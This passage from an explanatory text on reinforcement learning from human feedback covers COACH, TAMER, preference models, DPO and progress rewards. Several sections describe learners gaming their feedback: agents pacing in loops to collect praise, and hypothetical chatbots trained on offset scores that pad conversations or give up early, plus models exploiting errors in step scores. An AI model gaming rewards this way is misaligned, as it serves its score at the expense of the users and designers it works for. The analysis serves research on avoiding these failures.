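Suppose the trainer gives these rewards as feedback, and COACH uses a trace that doesn't fade (λ = 1). It credits going left with 14, whatever the discount factor. If γ is 0.5, going left is worth only 9, and COACH learns the wrong action.

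Setting λ to 0.5 would fix this example, but Shah and colleagues point out that λ can't fully replace γ. The policy gradient also gives less weight to later situations, whereas COACH weights updates at steps 0 and 10 equally. This matters when the same preference applies at both steps. Suppose a dog has a single preference for turning left or right, turning left is better by 1 at step 0, and turning right is better by 2 at step 10. With γ = 0.9, the later gain is worth only 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.7 at the start, so the dog should learn to turn left. COACH compares 1 with the undiscounted 2, so the dog learns to turn right.

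COACH gets the five-situation example right when it receives advantage feedback, which it was designed for. If γ is 0.5, an ideal trainer would scold the learner for going left, because 9 is less than 10, and COACH would learn to go right. The abstract by Shah and colleagues includes advantage feedback among the cases where COACH can behave suboptimally, but when they discuss that case, they accept that COACH should converge. Weighting early and late steps equally can still cause errors under advantage feedback if situations share preferences. If the dog had a separate preference for each turn, it could turn left at the first and right at the second.

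### E-COACH and a gap in its proof

Shah and colleagues proposed a repaired version called E-COACH, short for "episodic COACH". It counts the steps t since the start of the current attempt and makes two updates at each step:

e ← e + ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

θ ← θ + αγᵗ f e

The trace e starts at zero on each attempt and doesn't fade. An action at step t therefore receives a total credit of

γᵗ (f₁ + γf₂ + γ²f₃ + …)

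where f₁ is again the feedback on the action itself. Its later feedback is now discounted correctly, and actions later in the attempt count for less.

If the feedback is the task's true reward, E-COACH follows the policy gradient on average. Shah and colleagues conclude that it converges to a local optimum or a *saddle point*, where the gradient is zero but some small changes would still improve the policy. They conclude the same for advantage feedback, where the later terms average to zero.

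Their third case is correct-action feedback, where the trainer has a target policy in mind and gives 1 if the learner's action matches it and 0 otherwise. Always matching the target earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

Every mismatch removes a term from this sum, so the target policy earns the highest possible total. Shah and colleagues then assume that E-COACH gets close to the policy with the highest total. This assumption is stronger than what they proved for reward feedback, where E-COACH might stop at a local optimum.

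A bigger problem is that the sum has infinitely many terms only if the trainer keeps giving feedback forever. If reaching the goal ends the attempt, the praise stops there. In the corridor, a dog three steps from its house earns 1 + γ + γ² by walking straight in, which is 2.97 with γ = 0.99. If it walks to the door and then paces back and forth, it earns about 50.7, even though every second step of the pacing earns 0. Each step away from the door keeps the attempt going, so the dog can earn more praise later. The target policy no longer has the highest total, so the proof fails for tasks like this one. Q-learning fell into the same kind of loop in MacGlashan and colleagues' simulations.

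COACH without an eligibility trace would go into the house because it doesn't add up later feedback. E-COACH has to add up later feedback to learn from true rewards, so it can get caught in loops.

No algorithm can resolve this conflict from the numbers alone. Suppose two trainers both give a dog 1 for every step towards the house and 0 for every step away. One intends the numbers as rewards with a discount factor of 0.99, so the best policy is to pace back and forth. The other intends them as "correct" and "incorrect" and wants the dog to go inside. The dog gets identical feedback from both, so any policy it learns will be wrong for one of them. The designer has to find out what the trainer means, or tell the trainer how the learner will interpret the feedback.

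Shah and colleagues' argument works if the dog returns to its starting point whenever it enters the house, because correct steps then earn 1 forever. It also works if the trainer gives 0 for a correct action and −1 for a wrong one, because the target policy then has a total of 0, which no other policy can beat, even if the attempt ends.

Those numbers make the target policy the best one, but a learner may still not find it. While the learner still makes many mistakes, ending the attempt early can give it a higher return than finishing the task, as with the pit in the maze.

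## Tests on simulated learners and human trainers

In a simulation, researchers can define exactly what the feedback means and then test which learners work well with it. MacGlashan and colleagues did this in a grid of 8 by 5 cells. The learner started in one corner and had to reach the other corner on the same long edge. Reaching it earned 5, and each of the six cells in between cost 1. Walking straight across takes seven steps and earns 5 − 6 = −1. The best route goes around those six cells, takes nine steps and earns 5.

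They tried three kinds of feedback:

- task reward: the 5 and the −1s just described, and 0 for every other step;
- correct-action praise: +5 for finishing, +1 for any step that matches a best policy, −1 for entering a penalty cell and 0 otherwise;
- advantage feedback: A^π for the learner's current policy, calculated from the task reward.

Each learner ran 99 times with each kind of feedback, and the median number of steps to the goal was recorded. An attempt ended after 1,000 steps if the learner had not reached the goal.

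| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER (simplified) | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Did poorly without a trace |
| Correct-action praise | Failed, because it avoided finishing | Did best | Did well, slightly behind TAMER |
| Advantage | Did poorly for a long time; 14% of runs were still poor after 100 attempts | Did very badly at first; 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

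Each learner did best with the feedback it was designed for. Q-learning's failure with correct-action praise is another case of the looping problem. Its discount factor was 0.99, so future praise counted almost as much as immediate praise, and finishing the task ended the praise.

COACH did poorly on task reward because, without an eligibility trace, the reward of 5 at the goal strengthened only the last step. When MacGlashan and colleagues added a trace with λ = 0.9, COACH learned to behave reasonably, though more slowly than Q-learning. They report results with this trace only for task reward, so they don't show that any single version of COACH works with all three kinds of feedback.

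The measures also hide poor performance. A learner that walked straight through the penalty cells would take seven steps and look better than one that took the best route. A median can look good even when almost half the runs fail. With advantage feedback, the median TAMER run came close to COACH after about ten attempts, even though 29% of runs timed out on every attempt.

### Why two learners struggled with advantage feedback

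Unlearning can't explain the 29% of TAMER runs that never improved, because praise never lowers an estimate under the simplified rule. One possible cause is that the rule favours the action the learner takes most often. Suppose a situation offers four actions worth 1, 1.1, 0 and 0, and the learner currently prefers the first. The simulated TAMER chose at random 20% of the time, so it would take the first action on 85% of visits and each of the others on 5%. The average value is then V^π = 0.85 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.1 = 0.905, which gives the first action an advantage of +0.095 and the better second action +0.195.

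Each time the learner tries the better action, the trainer gives it twice as much praise as the action the learner favours. But the learner takes its favoured action 17 times as often, so that action's total praise grows about eight times as fast, and the learner never switches. The published version of TAMER would have predicted 0.095 for the favoured action and 0.195 for the better one, so it would have chosen correctly. The simulation may therefore have made TAMER look worse than it is, although we can't tell how many of the failed runs got stuck this way.

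Q-learning had a different problem in this simulation because it always took the action with the highest estimate, choosing at random only to break ties. Once one action has the highest estimate, the policy takes it every time, so V^π equals that action's value and its advantage is exactly 0. If the simulated trainer calculated the advantage from this greedy policy, it gave no feedback on anything the learner did in that situation, however bad the action was. The learner could switch to another action only if its estimates of later situations changed enough to give that action the highest estimate.

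COACH chose its actions at random, weighted by its preferences, so it kept trying alternatives and getting informative feedback on them. Part of its lead with advantage feedback may come from this exploration rather than from how it interprets the feedback. A fairer comparison would let all three learners explore equally.

### A second grid with different results

Shah and colleagues ran a similar comparison in a 10-by-10 grid, with E-COACH in place of COACH and the original version of TAMER. They gave each learner 150 attempts of at most 1,000 steps and averaged the reward over ten runs. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with task reward, as expected for a learner that looks only one step ahead, and had difficulty with advantage feedback.

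Several differences could explain why Q-learning worked with advantage feedback here. It had 50% more attempts. The description of the experiment doesn't say how it chose its actions, so it may also have explored. Sometimes acting at random would at least have given it feedback on actions it didn't usually take.

Chance could also have played a part. If 14% of runs fail, a set of ten runs has about a 22% chance of containing no failures (0.86¹⁰). A single failure among the ten would lower the average only modestly, and a reader could easily mistake the result for slow learning.

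The disagreement about correct-action praise is harder to explain, because Shah and colleagues gave no bonus for finishing, which should make looping even more attractive than in the first grid.

Q-learning could still have succeeded if its discount factor was low, or if the program put the learner back at the start and counted the praise that followed. The published description doesn't include either detail, so the result doesn't show that Q-learning is safe with praise for correct actions in a task that ends at the goal.

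### The same step after three different histories

Simulated trainers give advantage feedback because they are programmed to. To test whether people give similar feedback, MacGlashan and colleagues used the task in which trainers taught a virtual dog to keep off green squares and gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50.

The experimenters told each trainer that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog followed the shortest permitted route. Each trainer then watched the dog walk to the goal three times and judged every step.

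The dog followed a script and ignored the feedback. On the first two walks it behaved as its label suggested. On the third it always made the detour, so everyone judged the same first step from the same square:

| Behaviour on the first two walks | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

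The first row differed significantly from each of the other two. A fixed reward function can't produce this result, because the situation and the action were identical. The high median in the first row suggests that most people praised the improvement while a smaller number scolded it strongly.

Trainers gave a similar number of judgements before the critical step whatever the dog's history, so tiredness can't easily explain why one group praised the dog and the others scolded it.

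But the trainers had an unusually clear idea of the dog's policy, because the researchers had labelled it and the dog then behaved exactly the same way twice. Some people may have reacted as much to being told that the dog was bad as to what it did. The experiment also tested only one step of one task, and that step was never the best one available, so it didn't measure how much people's praise for a perfect step shrinks.

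### A standard between the learner's and the ideal

The middle row doesn't fit the advantage. A dog that always makes the detour is following its policy, so the advantage of that step is 0, but people gave it −18.3 points on average, which was significantly below zero. The last row doesn't fit either. A dog whose behaviour gets worse should get more negative feedback than one that always makes the detour. Its average was less negative, although the difference was not statistically significant.

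A fixed standard would explain why people scolded the dog for continuing to make the detour, since the detour is never the best route. But it can't explain the praise after bad behaviour. A mixture of the two explains more:

f = w A^π + (1 − w) A*

The first part compares the step with the dog's usual behaviour, and the second compares it with the best possible behaviour. Suppose people judge the first step as the start of the whole detour. Let the detour be 18 points worse than the best route, and let walking through the green squares be 122 points worse than the detour. With w = 0.2, the mixture gives:

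| Earlier behaviour | Advantage A^π | Optimal advantage A* | Mixture | Observed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +122 | −18 | +10 | +9.8 |
| Alright | 0 | −18 | −14.4 | −18.3 |
| Good | −18 | −18 | −18 | −10.8 |

These numbers are chosen to fit, so the match isn't evidence for the formula. The mixture also can't produce milder feedback after good behaviour than after mediocre behaviour. If that difference is real, we would need another explanation, such as trainers' willingness to forgive a good dog for one lapse.

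If both advantages start from the same value for the step, the mixture amounts to judging the step against a standard somewhere between the learner's present behaviour and the ideal. That seems natural for a teacher, and it would also help the learner. A pure advantage trainer gives no feedback to a greedy learner that always takes the same mediocre action, whereas these trainers would give it negative feedback.

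The fixed part can even help a learner escape a local optimum. The dog may settle for a reward of 2 on the left because it rarely finds the path to 5 beyond the gate on the right. If it always turns left, turning right has an advantage of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and turning left has an advantage of 0. The optimal advantage is 0 for turning right and −3 for turning left. With w = 0.2, the mixture gives −0.3 for right and −2.4 for left, so a learner that tries both will come to prefer turning right, where it can practise the path beyond the gate.

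Ratings of recorded robots also suggest that people partly use a standard unrelated to the robot's progress. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) showed online participants five versions of a robot making tea. Eighteen people rated the robot's performance from 0 to 100 as it worked, and another 18 estimated how much of the task it had completed.

In one version the robot dropped the cup at the beginning and then carried out the remaining movements. At the last step, people rated its performance at 91.0, close to the 95.1 they gave a flawless robot, although the other group put its progress at only 23.4. In another version the robot dropped the cup harmlessly onto the table, and the ratings still fell sharply. People seem to have judged how well the robot was moving at that moment.

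A rating of this kind is neither an advantage nor an optimal advantage, because once the cup is gone, no movement can finish the task, and a clean movement is worth no more than a clumsy one. But the robot in these recordings could not learn, and people rating a recording may have a different aim from people trying to change what a learner does next.

### What happens when a learner replays old feedback

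If people's standards change even partly with the learner's behaviour, old feedback goes out of date. This is a problem for neural networks because they usually need many updates to learn, so their designers often store past experience in a *replay buffer* and train on it repeatedly.

Deep COACH, the version of COACH in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, stores each +1 or −1 the trainer gives in a window with up to ten of the steps that led to it. At every time step, it draws 16 stored windows at random and updates its policy from all of them.

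The stored actions came from an older policy, so Deep COACH weights each one by

(probability of the action under the current policy) / (probability when the learner took it)

Suppose a dog at the fork took the path 20% of the time when the trainer gave the feedback and takes it 80% of the time now. The weight is 80/20 = 4 for the path and 20/80 = 0.25 for the flower bed. After weighting, the path makes up 80% of the stored data (20% × 4) and the flower bed makes up 20% (80% × 0.25), as if the dog had collected the data with its present policy.

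This corrects how often each action appears but leaves the feedback itself unchanged. The trainer gave +0.8 for the path and −0.2 for the bed, but would now give +0.2 and −0.8. The outdated feedback does no harm at the fork, because both values have dropped by 0.6 and COACH's average update depends only on the difference between them, which is still 1.

The correction fails when the feedback for different actions was given at different times. Of the three actions worth 0, 1 and 2, suppose a trainer gives the middle one +1 while the learner is still doing the worst. Once the learner has mastered the best action, the trainer would give −1 for the middle action and 0 for the best. But if the learner never tries the middle action again, the buffer holds only the old +1 for it. The weight can shrink that praise as the action becomes rarer, but it can't make it negative. The correction also fails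 if the learner's later behaviour has changed what an action leads to, because the gap between the actions is then wrong.

Replay also changes the effect of silence. In the original COACH, the policy stays the same when a satisfied trainer stops giving feedback. Deep COACH stores only windows that end in praise or scolding and keeps updating from them while the trainer is silent, so old feedback in the buffer can still change behaviour the trainer was satisfied with.

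Two of the researchers trained Deep COACH in Minecraft, once to walk to a gold block and once to patrol the edge of a room. It learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 feedback presses. The researchers' feedback declined as the learner improved, as expected if feedback depends on the policy, but they knew the theory, which may have influenced how they gave feedback.

Towards the end of the patrol task, the learner sometimes cut across the middle of the room. The researchers attributed this to a few updates from the replay buffer that made it briefly forget. It nearly always recovered after a few more updates, whereas Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, sometimes forgot permanently. The researchers don't report whether the harmful updates came from especially old feedback, so the lapses could also be ordinary forgetting, in which later updates to a neural network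 overwrite what it learned earlier.

Deep COACH also departs from the theory behind its weights. The theory requires the learner to sample actions from its policy, but Deep COACH always took the most probable action so that the trainer could follow its behaviour. A separate term kept the policy close to uniform over its three actions. This helped the learner respond quickly to new feedback, but it probably also kept most of the weights near 1, in which case they corrected very little.

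### Success with feedback treated as a fixed reward

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, optimized human feedback as part of the reward, which the arguments so far advise against, and it worked. Fifty people with no training in the method watched a learner play and continuously rated how well it was doing by moving a mouse over a window. The software turned the mouse's position into a number between −1 and 1, added it to the task reward at every step and passed the sum to a standard reinforcement learning program with a discount factor of 0.99.

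The three games were bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and catching an opponent who hides in a maze. After ten minutes of human feedback, the learner's success rate in the mazes was up to 30% higher than that of the same program without feedback. The advantage in bowling was slight. Averaged over all 50 trainers, the method also beat an improved Deep TAMER in the mazes by up to 40 percentage points, although Deep TAMER learned only from human feedback, without the task reward.

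The task rewards and the limits on the length of each attempt may explain why these learners didn't go round in circles collecting praise. In the mazes, the task reward included −1 for every step and +10 for success, while human feedback could add at most +1 per step. If the program added the two numbers without rescaling them, no step before the end could have a total reward above 0, so going in circles could not increase the learner's total, however generous the trainer was. Attempts in the maze also lasted at most 15 seconds, and a game of bowling always has ten rolls.

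The task reward thus defined success, and the feedback mostly helped the learner achieve it sooner. For example, after two minutes of feedback, learners guided by the 15 trainers with the best scores on a set of cognitive tests were exploring the treasure maze faster than learners without feedback. The study is good evidence that summing human feedback can be useful when a reliable penalty for wasted time outweighs the feedback. It doesn't show that feedback can define the task on its own, and it didn't include a learner that treats feedback as an advantage.

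When the trainers left, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with a neural network that had learned to predict their feedback, f, from the situation, s, and the action, a. This assumes that feedback follows a fixed rule, f = H(s,a), and a colleague on the project soon questioned that assumption.

### Signs that standards drift within a session

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, went back to the recordings of the same 50 people. They suspected that trainers praise exploration early on and later expect the learner to head for its goal. To check, they plotted short clips of play as points on a map, with similar-looking clips close together, and coloured each point by the feedback the clip had received. For most trainers there was no clear pattern. They also found that nearly identical clips at least 100 time steps apart could receive very different feedback.

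This is what we would expect if feedback depended on the learner's policy, but many other causes would produce the same result. A trainer's attention may wander, the mouse may lag behind the action, and two three-image clips can look alike even though the learner has already searched that part of the maze in only one of them. People can also be inconsistent when nothing is learning. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated a fixed set of recordings and often gave different ratings to behaviour that had earned similar reward.

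As a remedy, Ji and Chen compared clips only within windows of ten, which covered five seconds, because they assumed that a trainer's standard hardly changes in that time. Each window yields 45 pairs, and they treated a pair as a tie if the two feedback values differed by less than 5% of the feedback range. They then trained a replacement for the human trainer on these comparisons instead of the raw values.

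Learners taught by the 15 trainers who had scored best on the cognitive tests did better in all three games than under the original method. They did worse when the researchers dropped the five-second windows. If inconsistency were only random noise from one moment to the next, comparing neighbouring clips should not have helped, so something in the feedback probably drifts over time. The drift could still come from tiredness, or from a trainer getting used to the mouse.

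With all 50 trainers, the method did slightly worse than the original in the treasure maze. A version in which the 50 trained models voted on each comparison did best in every case. So differences between people seem to matter at least as much as drift within one person's feedback, and none of the simulated trainers in the grid experiments reproduces those differences.

### What trainers think the learner has learned

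Trainers can only respond to the policy they believe the learner has. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, the robot did not learn from the teaching, but its scripted movements and glances led people to change how they taught, for example by exaggerating their demonstrations. Conversely, a robot may update its policy at every step without the teacher noticing until the change in its behaviour is large enough to see.

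These studies mostly concern demonstrations and corrections, but the same presumably applies to praise. If trainers notice progress late, their feedback is an advantage measured against an older policy, which some learners handle better than feedback that perfectly tracks their current policy. If trainers imagine progress that hasn't happened, they will withdraw praise too early.

Few researchers have directly measured how human feedback depends on the learner's behaviour. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that earlier work had examined how a robot's competence affects people's trust and expectations, but not how those impressions change their feedback. In August 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* still cited the 2017 virtual-dog experiment for the claim that feedback depends on the policy,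 and did not treat the claim as established for other kinds of signal.

A stronger version of that experiment would leave out the labels, so that trainers had to judge the dog from its behaviour alone. It would also include a step that is the best available. If trainers' praise follows the advantage, praise for that step would fall to zero once the dog always takes it, while a trainer who praises correct actions would keep giving the same amount.

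## The same mistake with rewards learned from human comparisons

Many designers now show a person two short stretches of behaviour, called *segments*, and ask which is better, instead of asking for a number. A program then searches for a reward function that would explain the person's choices, and a learner maximizes that function. This is the usual form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which companies have used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT.

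The designer still has to decide how to interpret people's choices, and usually assumes that they add up the rewards in each segment and prefer the segment with the larger total. If people judge segments in some other way, the fitted numbers aren't rewards, and a learner that adds them up can end up circling like the dog outside its house.

### Two models of a choice

Suppose a dog loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching its house. One segment shows it taking two steps towards the house, and another shows it taking two steps away. The rewards in each segment add up to −2. This sum is called the *partial return*, and the standard model uses it to predict choices:

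probability of choosing segment 1 = L(partial return of 1 − partial return of 2)

Here L(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which is 50% at x = 0 and approaches 100% as x grows. Since the two walks have the same partial return, the model predicts that half the time people will choose the dog walking away.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge segments by *regret*, which measures how far the actions fell short of the best ones:

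regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)] = −Σ A*(s,a)

probability of choosing segment 1 = L(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

Each step away from the house loses 1 point and makes the way back one step longer, so its optimal advantage is −2. Walking away therefore has a regret of 4, and walking towards the house has a regret of 0. The regret model predicts that people will choose the dog walking home 98% of the time.

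When nothing happens by chance, regret also equals V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)], so it depends on where a segment starts and ends. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet with one that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The speeding car has the higher partial return, because only the other car has lost points so far, but it also has the higher regret.

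The regret model assumes that people can recognize the best action and that they prefer good decisions to lucky outcomes, so it doesn't fit someone who judges decisions by how they turn out. But in a grid-world task, it predicted people's choices better than partial return did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies. Partial return remains popular partly because it is simpler to use (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025).

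### Adding up a learned advantage

In a 2023 follow-up, Knox and colleagues asked what happens if people choose by regret but the designer assumes they choose by partial return. Both models add up some number g(s,a) over the steps of a segment, and the program fits g to the choices people made. If people choose by regret, the fitted g approximates A*, and the designer mistakes it for a reward.

Using an exact A* as a reward would do no harm, because its highest value in every situation is 0, so it is safe to add up. In simulations on 100 grids, Q-learning learned faster from A* than from the task's own reward, because A* shows immediately whether a step was right. A fitted approximation of A* also worked better than the task's reward. These results may explain why the standard method works well despite its doubtful assumption. But a learner with A* doesn't need to add anything up, since it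 can just choose the action with the highest value.

The approximation causes trouble when its highest value in some situation isn't 0. Comparisons between equally long segments make this error likely, because adding the same amount c to every step changes both segments' totals equally. The predicted choices stay the same, so the data can't determine c.

Suppose the program has learned the dog's A* correctly except for c:

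| Amount added to every step (c) | Step away | Step towards the house | One step away and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| +1.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +1 |
| −1.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 | −5 |

With c = 1.5, pacing earns 1 point per round trip, so a far-sighted dog that adds up these numbers never goes in. With c = −1.5, even a correct step loses the dog 1.5 points, so it wants to end the lesson quickly and may prefer to jump into a pit if the house is far away. A dog that just chooses the step with the highest value walks home in all three cases, because the step towards the house always ranks first.

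Knox and colleagues tested whether such loops explain when the two ways of using the learned function give different results. They used 90 grid worlds of at most ten cells. The best policy eventually ends the task in 60 of them and continues forever in the other 30. They varied the number of comparisons, the segment length and whether the simulated people chose consistently, for a total of 1,080 runs.

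The two learners performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the remaining 75, whether the highest total reward available from any loop was positive or negative predicted which learner did better. A positive total made the learner that added up rewards avoid ending the task, and a negative total made it try to end the task. In the two exceptions, both learners were close to the best possible performance.

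This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. The grids were tiny, the choices were simulated, and the hypothesis came from a detailed analysis of 90 such grids.

A partial remedy is to let segments continue after the task ends, with blank steps that earn 0. Suppose one segment shows the dog taking three correct steps without reaching the house, and another shows it taking one step into the house followed by two blank steps. Both have a regret of 0, so people should choose each half the time. But if c = 1.5, the fitted totals are 4.5 and 1.5, and the model predicts that people will choose the longer walk 95% of the time. Fitting the model to people's actual choices therefore pushes c towards 0.

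On 30 larger grids, these extra steps brought the highest values closer to 0, but not all the way. It is less clear how much they improved behaviour. The main text and appendix suggest that they helped the learner that added up rewards, but two figure captions attribute the improvement to the learner that didn't add them up.

These loops have a different cause from those that arise when a trainer's standards change. A* stays the same throughout training, so a perfect estimate of it would contain no profitable loops, whereas feedback based on A^π can contain them even if a program records every judgement perfectly.

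### Learning the policy directly

A designer can avoid this error by never treating the learned function as a reward. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, proposed a method, CPL, that goes straight from people's choices to a policy. It uses a version of reinforcement learning in which the learner also gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. In that version,

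A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s)

where π*(a|s) is the probability that the best policy takes action a in situation s, and α sets the size of the bonus. CPL puts this into the regret model and adjusts the policy until it predicts people's choices:

probability of choosing segment 1 = L(α Σ log π over segment 1 − α Σ log π over segment 2)

This leaves out the discount factor for simplicity. The method also removes the unknown amount c, because the probabilities would no longer sum to 1 if the program raised every log-probability by the same amount.

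Hejna and colleagues compared CPL with P-IQL, a method that learns a reward function and then maximizes it, on six tasks for a simulated robot arm. With exact object positions as input and each segment used in only one comparison, CPL did better on five tasks. With images as input, the two methods did about equally well, but CPL trained about 1.6 times as fast.

A program that calculated regret made the choices in these tests. In four tests with 100 or 500 choices by real people, the results were mixed. On one dataset from a hopping robot, CPL scored 109.1 and P-IQL scored 88.6, but on one from a walking robot, CPL scored 48.3 and P-IQL scored 71.6. Hejna and colleagues suspect that CPL did poorly on the walking data because a single person made those choices using rules planned in advance.

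CPL also assumes that people judge an action by what the best policy would do next. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that a judgement should also depend on the policy that produced the segment. They score each action by

Q^π(s,a) − V*(s)

where π is the policy that the learner was following when someone recorded the segment.

The dog can turn left for a reward of 2 or right towards the gate, where the correct path leads to a reward of 5. Turning left scores 2 − 5 = −3. Turning right scores 0 if the dog will then take the correct path and −5 if it will take the wrong one. A person who judges the turn by what this dog will do next would therefore prefer right for a skilled dog and left for an unskilled one. A program given only the two turns, without the dog's skill, receives contradictory preferences for the same comparison.

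This is partly policy-dependent feedback, because V* is fixed but Q^π changes as the learner improves. Cho and colleagues' method therefore labels each segment with the policy that produced it. They tested the method, PPL, on the same six robot tasks, with data from one policy or from a mixture that included a policy that succeeded only 20% of the time. Averaged over the six tasks, with each segment compared only once, the success rates were:

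| Method | Data from one policy | Data from mixed policies |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 72% | 66% |
| P-IQL | 69% | 58% |
| CPL | 51% | 40% |

The labels seem to help most when the data are mixed. On a robot bin-picking task with mixed data, PPL succeeded 83.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% for CPL. But the simulated choices followed the kind of regret that PPL assumes, so the result doesn't show that people judge segments this way.

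P-IQL also beat CPL on all six tasks when the data came from one policy, although CPL had done better on most of them in Hejna and colleagues' comparison. Cho and colleagues had generated their choices slightly differently and thought theirs might be noisier. Learning the policy directly avoids loops, but these results don't show that it reliably outperforms learning a reward.

### Single replies and long conversations

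Language-model training has mostly avoided the problem by treating each reply as a complete task. People compare two replies to the same prompt, a program fits a score to their choices, and the model learns to write replies with high scores. Training doesn't add up these scores over later turns, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0.

Knox and colleagues point out that nobody had justified treating each reply separately for chatbots, whose conversations usually last several turns. Ignoring later turns is a strange choice if the scores are rewards, but it is correct if they are optimal advantages, because the best reply then already has the highest score. The code is the same in either case, so treating each reply separately hides the designer's mistake about what the scores mean.

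The mistake could start to matter if someone used the same scores to train a model over whole conversations. Comparisons between replies to one prompt don't determine how scores for different prompts should compare, so the program can add any amount to all the scores at a given point in a conversation without changing how well they fit the comparisons.

Suppose a customer-service chatbot can solve a problem now, with an advantage of 0, or first ask a needless question, with an advantage of −1. If the program has added 2 to every score, solving the problem immediately earns 2, while asking the question first earns 1 + 2 = 3. A chatbot that maximizes its total score therefore learns to prolong conversations.

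The opposite error can make the chatbot stop too early. Suppose helping a customer properly takes two replies, each with an advantage of 0, while giving up takes one reply with an advantage of −1. If the program has subtracted 2 from every score, helping earns −4 and giving up earns −3, so the chatbot gives up. A chatbot trained on single replies would behave correctly in both examples.

These examples follow from the mathematics, and Knox and colleagues didn't test them on language models. But they warn that such biases towards or against ending a task matter because RLHF is a main safeguard for these models. Agents that carry out long tasks avoid this error if they get a single reward at the end, for example when a program checks the final answer. The risk returns when a designer also scores each step and adds up the scores.

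*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, is a common way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate program to score replies. Hejna and colleagues show that it is a special case of CPL in which both segments are a single step from the same starting point. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that DPO still learns a reward function, only implicitly. The score of a reply is

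β log [π(reply) / π_ref(reply)]

where π_ref is the model before this training and β controls how far the new model may move away from it.

A reply consists of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the score is the sum of a similar term for each token. Several researchers interpret these terms as advantages. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the ideal result of DPO, in which every token after the first scores

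value of the reply after the token − value of the reply before it

Adding up these scores cancels the intermediate values and leaves the reward for the whole reply minus an amount that depends only on the prompt. Extra tokens therefore can't raise the total unless they make the finished reply better, just as potential-based bonuses can't give an agent a net gain for going in a loop.

This holds for a perfectly trained model, but token scores can change a lot during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) describes a method that learns how much credit each token should get. In one test, the 20% of tokens with the most credit early in training overlapped by only 33.6% with the top 20% at the end. The human choices were fixed, so only the model's estimates had changed.

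### Rewarding steps for progress

In mathematical reasoning, designers often want to reward individual steps because a reward for the final answer gives little information about where a solution went wrong. One option is to give points for every correct step, but if the points are added up, a model could gain by writing unnecessary steps. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) instead rewards a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the correct answer.

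They measure this chance with a separate model, the *prover*, which tries to finish the solution from each point. Suppose the prover's chance of success starts at 30% and goes to 60%, 40%, 60% and finally 100%. The four steps earn +0.3, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.4. The mistake in the second step and its correction in the third cancel out, so the total is 0.7, the improvement from 30% to 100%. A learner can safely add up these rewards because they are all measured against one fixed policy, the prover.

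The prover has to be different from the model being trained. Setlur and colleagues combine the usual Q-value with the prover's advantage, multiplied by a weight w. If the prover were the model itself, the combined reward would be

Q^π + wA^π = (1 + w)Q^π − wV^π

The last term is the same for every step the model could take next, so it drops out of the average update, as it does for COACH. This leaves the ordinary update with a larger step size, so rewarding a model for progress, judged by its own current standard, teaches it nothing extra.

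A prover that is much too strong or too weak doesn't help either. Suppose one possible step leaves the model with a 5% chance of success and another leaves it with 20%. A prover that makes several attempts and keeps the best one would have these chances:

| Attempts | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| 4 | 19% | 59% | 40 points |
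| 100 | 99.4% | almost 100% | 0.6 points |

The difference is much clearer with four attempts, but with 100 the prover nearly always succeeds, even after the worse step. Setlur and colleagues found that a moderate number of attempts worked best, and that a prover weaker than the model could also help.

They trained programs to predict the prover's progress and used them with models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, rewarding progress raised accuracy by more than 6% over scoring only complete solutions and made training five to six times as data-efficient. Using the predictions to search for solutions, without further training, raised accuracy by more than 8% for the same amount of computation.

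These tests had final answers that a computer could check, so they did not involve human standards. The cancellation also depends on accurate predictions. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that learned step scores can be biased and that models can learn to exploit errors in those scores.

### Whether annotators' standards move

The regret model assumes that people always compare behaviour with the same ideal. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models and can choose one answer, call it a tie or vote that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used these votes to test a similar assumption in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions hadn't changed.

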